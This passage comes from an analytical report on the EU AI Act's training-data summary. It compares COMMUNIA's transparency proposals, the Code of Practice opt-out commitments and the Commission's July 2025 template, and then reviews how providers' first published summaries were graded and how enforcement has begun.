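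The final Code contains more of what COMMUNIA wanted than Nobre's post suggests. It covers the crawlers and opt-out solutions from the February list. It does not require each provider to publish a list of excluded piracy sites, but providers commit not to crawl sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent commercial infringers. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

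It is less clear which dates the commitment covers. It applies to measures a provider adopts to comply with opt-outs "at the time of crawling", which could mean that the provider must publish what it honoured during each past crawl, or only what it honours now. COMMUNIA had already called similar wording in the first draft unclear. On the narrower reading, the photographer could find out how to opt out today, but not whether the company should have respected her opt-out last March.

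The opt-out commitments also leave a gap for datasets that other people compiled. They apply when a provider crawls the web itself or has someone do so on its behalf. The third draft would have required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether third parties had followed robots.txt when they collected their data. The drafters deleted that provision, which COMMUNIA reports had drawn criticism from every category of stakeholder. If the company took the photographer's pictures from such a dataset, she could not learn how they got there from its published crawler rules. The dataset list in the training-data summary would be more useful to her.

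Nobre's comparison is therefore strongest for creators who want to keep future work out of training. They need to know which signals crawlers follow, which even a very detailed summary of past training data may not include. Someone trying to prove that a company ignored an opt-out also needs information about the data, because a published policy is evidence only of what the company promised. Researchers and people concerned about their personal data get little from opt-out disclosure, and COMMUNIA itself had argued in September 2024 that the summary should serve them too.

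### Buick's case against relying on transparency

Buick's article went online in December 2024, before the template and the final Code, but its argument also applies to Nobre's preferred form of disclosure. He considers transparency necessary but not sufficient, because it helps people enforce existing copyright law but cannot fix a law that serves them badly. He doubts that the Act's copyright provisions will bring individual creators much material benefit, for three reasons.

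He expects the summaries to be too general to show whether a company used a particular work. Companies could keep detailed records in case of a dispute, but he sees a problem in the rule that lets them keep copies only as long as text and data mining requires. This problem seems solvable, because a company could delete the photographs and keep a log of web addresses and collection dates, which contains no copies of the works.

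Buick also raises the territorial problem that COMMUNIA and Keller saw in 2023, since most major developers are outside the EU. He worries that the rules could encourage companies to move training abroad. Publishing a list of crawlers does not change which country's law applies to the copying.

His most basic objection concerns the opt-out itself, which had no generally recognised technical standard when he wrote. Opt-out disclosure could help by showing creators which signals companies accept. But Buick doubts that opting out would lead to payment even if it worked perfectly. A developer would have to negotiate over millions of works, and the cost of finding and dealing with each owner would exceed what most works are worth to the developer. Automated licensing could reduce that cost, but it would also encourage people to claim ownership of works they had only reposted. A collective licensing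 body would have to handle far more works, of far more kinds, than any existing one, and each owner would receive very little.

He thinks developers are more likely to make deals with publishers and other companies that hold large collections. Those companies could then require authors to give up their right to opt out as a condition of publication, and little of the money would reach the authors.

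Much of this does not undermine Nobre's claim, because it is narrower. She argues that disclosure would help the opt-out system work, not that it would secure payment for creators, and COMMUNIA defends a system in which developers may use most published works without paying. Knowing which signals the company honours would help a photographer who only wants her pictures left out of the next model, but it would do much less for one who hopes to earn money from training. If she had to sign away her opt-out to work for the magazine, the most useful disclosure for her might be the name of the licensor, which COMMUNIA requested in its September blog post but left out of the submission.

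## The AI Office template of July 2025 compared with the proposals

The AI Office presented its outline of the template on 17 January 2025 to stakeholders working on the copyright part of the Code of Practice, and gave them two weeks to comment. The outline covered every stage of training, as COMMUNIA had wanted, and included a section on opt-outs. It did not require complete lists of sources. A provider would have to name a dataset only if it made up more than 5% of the data in its category (publicly accessible datasets, for example). For scraped material, the provider would list the top 10% of domains for each type of data, such as text or images.

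Stakeholders disagreed about these thresholds. COMMUNIA reported in April 2025 that civil society organisations and rightholders wanted complete lists of domains and datasets. Providers opposed disclosing any domain names and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets were large enough to name. COMMUNIA's own submission of September 2024 had asked for less than the civil society position it described, requesting only the top domains.

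Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), written with the Mozilla Foundation, called for a list of all datasets and gave two reasons against a threshold. A provider could split a large collection such as Common Crawl into smaller ones by language or country, each below 5%. A single threshold would also favour some kinds of data over others, because text takes up much less space than video.

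### What the final template requires

The Commission kept thresholds but addressed both problems. In the template of 24 July 2025, a publicly available dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3% of the public data of the same modality used for training, and providers may not split a dataset to get below 3%. Suppose a company trains on 100 terabytes of public video and 10 terabytes of public text. If the outline's 5% applied to both together, the company would name only datasets above 5.5 terabytes, which might leave out all the text. Under the final rule, the threshold for text would be 0.3 terabytes.

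The template has three sections. In the first, providers identify themselves and the model, describe the languages in the training data, and give the month they last collected data. They also tick one of three very broad ranges for the amount of data in each modality. A model trained on 2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) falls into the same range as one trained on 9 trillion.

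The second section covers the sources of the data, where the Commission moved closer to the providers' position on several points. The final template omits the outline's requirement to give the overall size of each type of source, which would have shown roughly how much of the data a company had scraped and how much it had licensed. Providers must name private third-party datasets only if their use is already publicly known; otherwise they must describe them in general terms. For data licensed from rightholders, they need only state whether they have any licences and for which modalities.

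The European Commission justifies the limited disclosure on licences on the grounds that the rightholders concerned are parties to the agreements. In the earlier example, the magazine is a party to the agreement with the AI company, but the photographer may not be. She could learn from the summary that the company had licensed some images, but not from whom.

Providers must give more information about material they scrape themselves. They have to name their crawlers, explain the crawlers' purpose and behaviour, state the collection period and describe the kinds of websites scraped. They must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. A single list replaces the outline's separate lists for each modality. It should be "representative" across modalities, but the template does not explain how to achieve this. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains,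 whichever is lower.

Suppose a large provider and a small one each scrape 2 million domains. The large provider has to list 200,000. For the small one, 5% would be 100,000, but it only has to list 1,000. A photographer whose own website ranks 500,000th won't find it on either list. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain and used its content for training, but answering is voluntary. If a provider refuses, the photographer has to rely on ordinary legal remedies.

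Even a site near the top of the ranking can be hard to find. Providers list only the main domain, such as example.com, so a portfolio hosted on a subdomain of a website builder would appear under the builder's name along with thousands of others. The list also leaves out websites whose content the provider got from a ready-made public dataset such as Common Crawl. To check those, the photographer would have to know which version of the dataset the provider used and search it.

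The third section covers opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Providers must state whether they have signed the Code of Practice and describe how they respect opt-outs "before and during data collection". The description must include the protocols they honour and, where applicable, those honoured by third parties that supplied datasets. This partly fills the gap the Code left for datasets compiled by others.

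The outline had also asked how providers remove opted-out works after they have finished collecting data. If the photographer opts out after the company has copied her pictures but before training begins, the final template does not clearly require the company to explain whether it would remove them. It also does not ask for the cut-off date for new opt-outs that COMMUNIA had proposed.

Nobre's post on the Code predates the template and so does not assess it. The template requires some of the opt-out disclosure she wanted, and it applies to all providers, including those that have not signed the Code. But it does not require them to say when they began honouring each protocol.

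The table below compares the wording of the outline and the template with what COMMUNIA had requested since 2023. The comparison is independent of both COMMUNIA and the AI Office.

| COMMUNIA's request | January 2025 outline | Final template |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all training data | Yes | Yes |
| List the top domains | Top 10% for each modality | Top 10% in a single list |
| Show the weight of each domain | No | No |
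| State whether licences are exclusive | No; only the amount of licensed data | No; only whether licences exist and for which modalities |
| Name the opt-out protocols honoured | Yes, with measures for removing works after collection | Yes, including third parties' protocols where applicable |
| Explain how output filters protect users' rights | No | No |
| Relief for small companies | Shorter domain list, except for models with systemic risk | Shorter domain list, without that exception |
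| Relief for open-source developers | None specified | None; they must publish a summary too |

The template comes closest to COMMUNIA's proposals on scope and opt-out protocols. It requires a list of domains but not their weights, and it reveals less about the composition of the data than the outline would have. Its relief for small companies is generous and lacks the outline's exception, so it could apply even to a small company with one of the most powerful models.

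### COMMUNIA's statements after the template

COMMUNIA does not appear to have published an assessment of the final template. Its later statements on transparency concern a European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI, which the German member Axel Voss drafted. Nobre and Leander Nielbock had responded to his first draft in *A first look into the JURI draft report on copyright and AI*.

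COMMUNIA's most relevant statement is *INI on copyright and generative AI: Final assessment and recommendation*, published on 26 January 2026, two days before the Legal Affairs Committee voted. An INI is an own-initiative report, which does not oblige the Commission to propose a law. The draft report called for an itemised list of every copyright-protected work used in training. COMMUNIA wrote that it supports transparency standards that "effectively complement the opt-out framework", but considered such a list "practically impossible" for large models. COMMUNIA does not discuss in the post whether the template meets those transparency standards.

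Neither does COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI: After the vote* (2026). In that post, COMMUNIA welcomed several of the committee's changes and warned against giving press publishers "full control" over AI uses of their content. In June 2026, COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) made nine recommendations in response to a Commission consultation on possible copyright legislation, including a broader research exception and a levy on commercial AI systems to support public sources of information such as Wikipedia and libraries. None of the nine concerns the training-data summary, so it is unclear from the submission whether COMMUNIA is satisfied with the template.

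### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

The European Parliament adopted the report on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. In the resolution, also titled *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament still calls for the itemised list. It also asks the Commission to keep improving the template with providers and other stakeholders, and to treat it as a "living" document that needs regular updates.

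Parliament's most far-reaching idea is a rebuttable presumption of use. If a provider had not fully met the resolution's transparency requirements, a court would presume that it had used a claimant's work, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. The photographer would then no longer need evidence that the company had copied her pictures, which is the hardest part of her case to prove. The presumption would not by itself establish that the company copied them after she opted out.

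COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) calls the rebuttable presumption "more proportionate and legally sound" than the irrebuttable one in Voss's original draft. But the presumption depends on transparency requirements that include the itemised list. If COMMUNIA is right that nobody could compile such a list for a large model, every large provider would fail the requirements and face the presumption. The presumption would be easier to defend if it applied only to providers that failed to complete the existing template.

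In July 2026, the European Commission defended the template in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, calling it a "clear and uniform framework". It promised to monitor how providers use the template and to revise it if necessary. It also said it would explore other ways for rightholders to get the information they need, and that it was finishing a study on a central registry of opt-outs. The registry would use digital fingerprints to recognise works wherever they appear, so a photographer's opt-out could still apply when other sites repost her pictures.

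### The first published summaries

Whether the template works also depends on how providers complete it. Blankvoort and colleagues developed a way to grade summaries when hardly any existed. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether a provider had given a contact address, and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, with more weight for more important items. One researcher scored each document and another verified the result.

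The checks produced overall scores for transparency and usefulness. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people can find and understand it.

The team graded the five documents it had found by January 2026. One was a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as the summary the Act requires.

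| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

These grades measure the quality of the documents, not whether they comply with the law. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as compulsory, so a provider could lose marks for omitting something it had no duty to disclose. A high grade also doesn't necessarily mean readers learn much about the data. Bria AI could score well without naming its sources because it stated that it trained only on licensed material, and the template requires very little information about such material.

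Large providers took much longer to publish summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had released new models in the second half of 2025 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI had all published at least one, as had the Chinese companies ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The Lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It calls this list preliminary. Some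 of these models may not need a separate summary, because the Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the content would be identical.

Most large providers received mediocre grades. OpenAI's language models got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, most of Anthropic's models C and D+, and Google's C+ and C. The best grades went mainly to smaller developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. COMMUNIA had wanted lighter duties for such developers. Several of them have completed the template better than much richer companies, though the grades do not measure how much work the summaries took.

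The domain list has been the biggest failure. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers that mentioned Common Crawl did not specify the version, and some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, has the same problem. Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The template's instructions explicitly require providers to list names, and even suggest a downloadable file, though OpenAI might point to the Commission's notice, which refers to a summary of the domains in "narrative form".

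The photographer would learn little from this document about whether OpenAI had used her pictures. It gives the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026 and names Common Crawl without specifying a version. The section on opt-outs is more useful in this case, which is consistent with the ranking Nobre made before any of these summaries existed. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and states that it is designed to follow robots.txt. With that information, the magazine could block GPTBot from then on, but OpenAI does not say whether it would respect an opt-out in the pictures' metadata.

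### Enforcement in late 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, besides fining providers, the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though that figure does not show how many people check summaries.

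The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, which cites the news outlet Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with the summary requirement. In early December the tracker described fines as a risk for providers but did not mention any imposed by the AI Office.

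The Commission has also opened an online tool through which anyone can report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's authority, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The photographer could use the tool to report that a company had listed categories of websites instead of domain names. The AI Office could then order the company to correct its summary, but it would not check whether the company had used her pictures.
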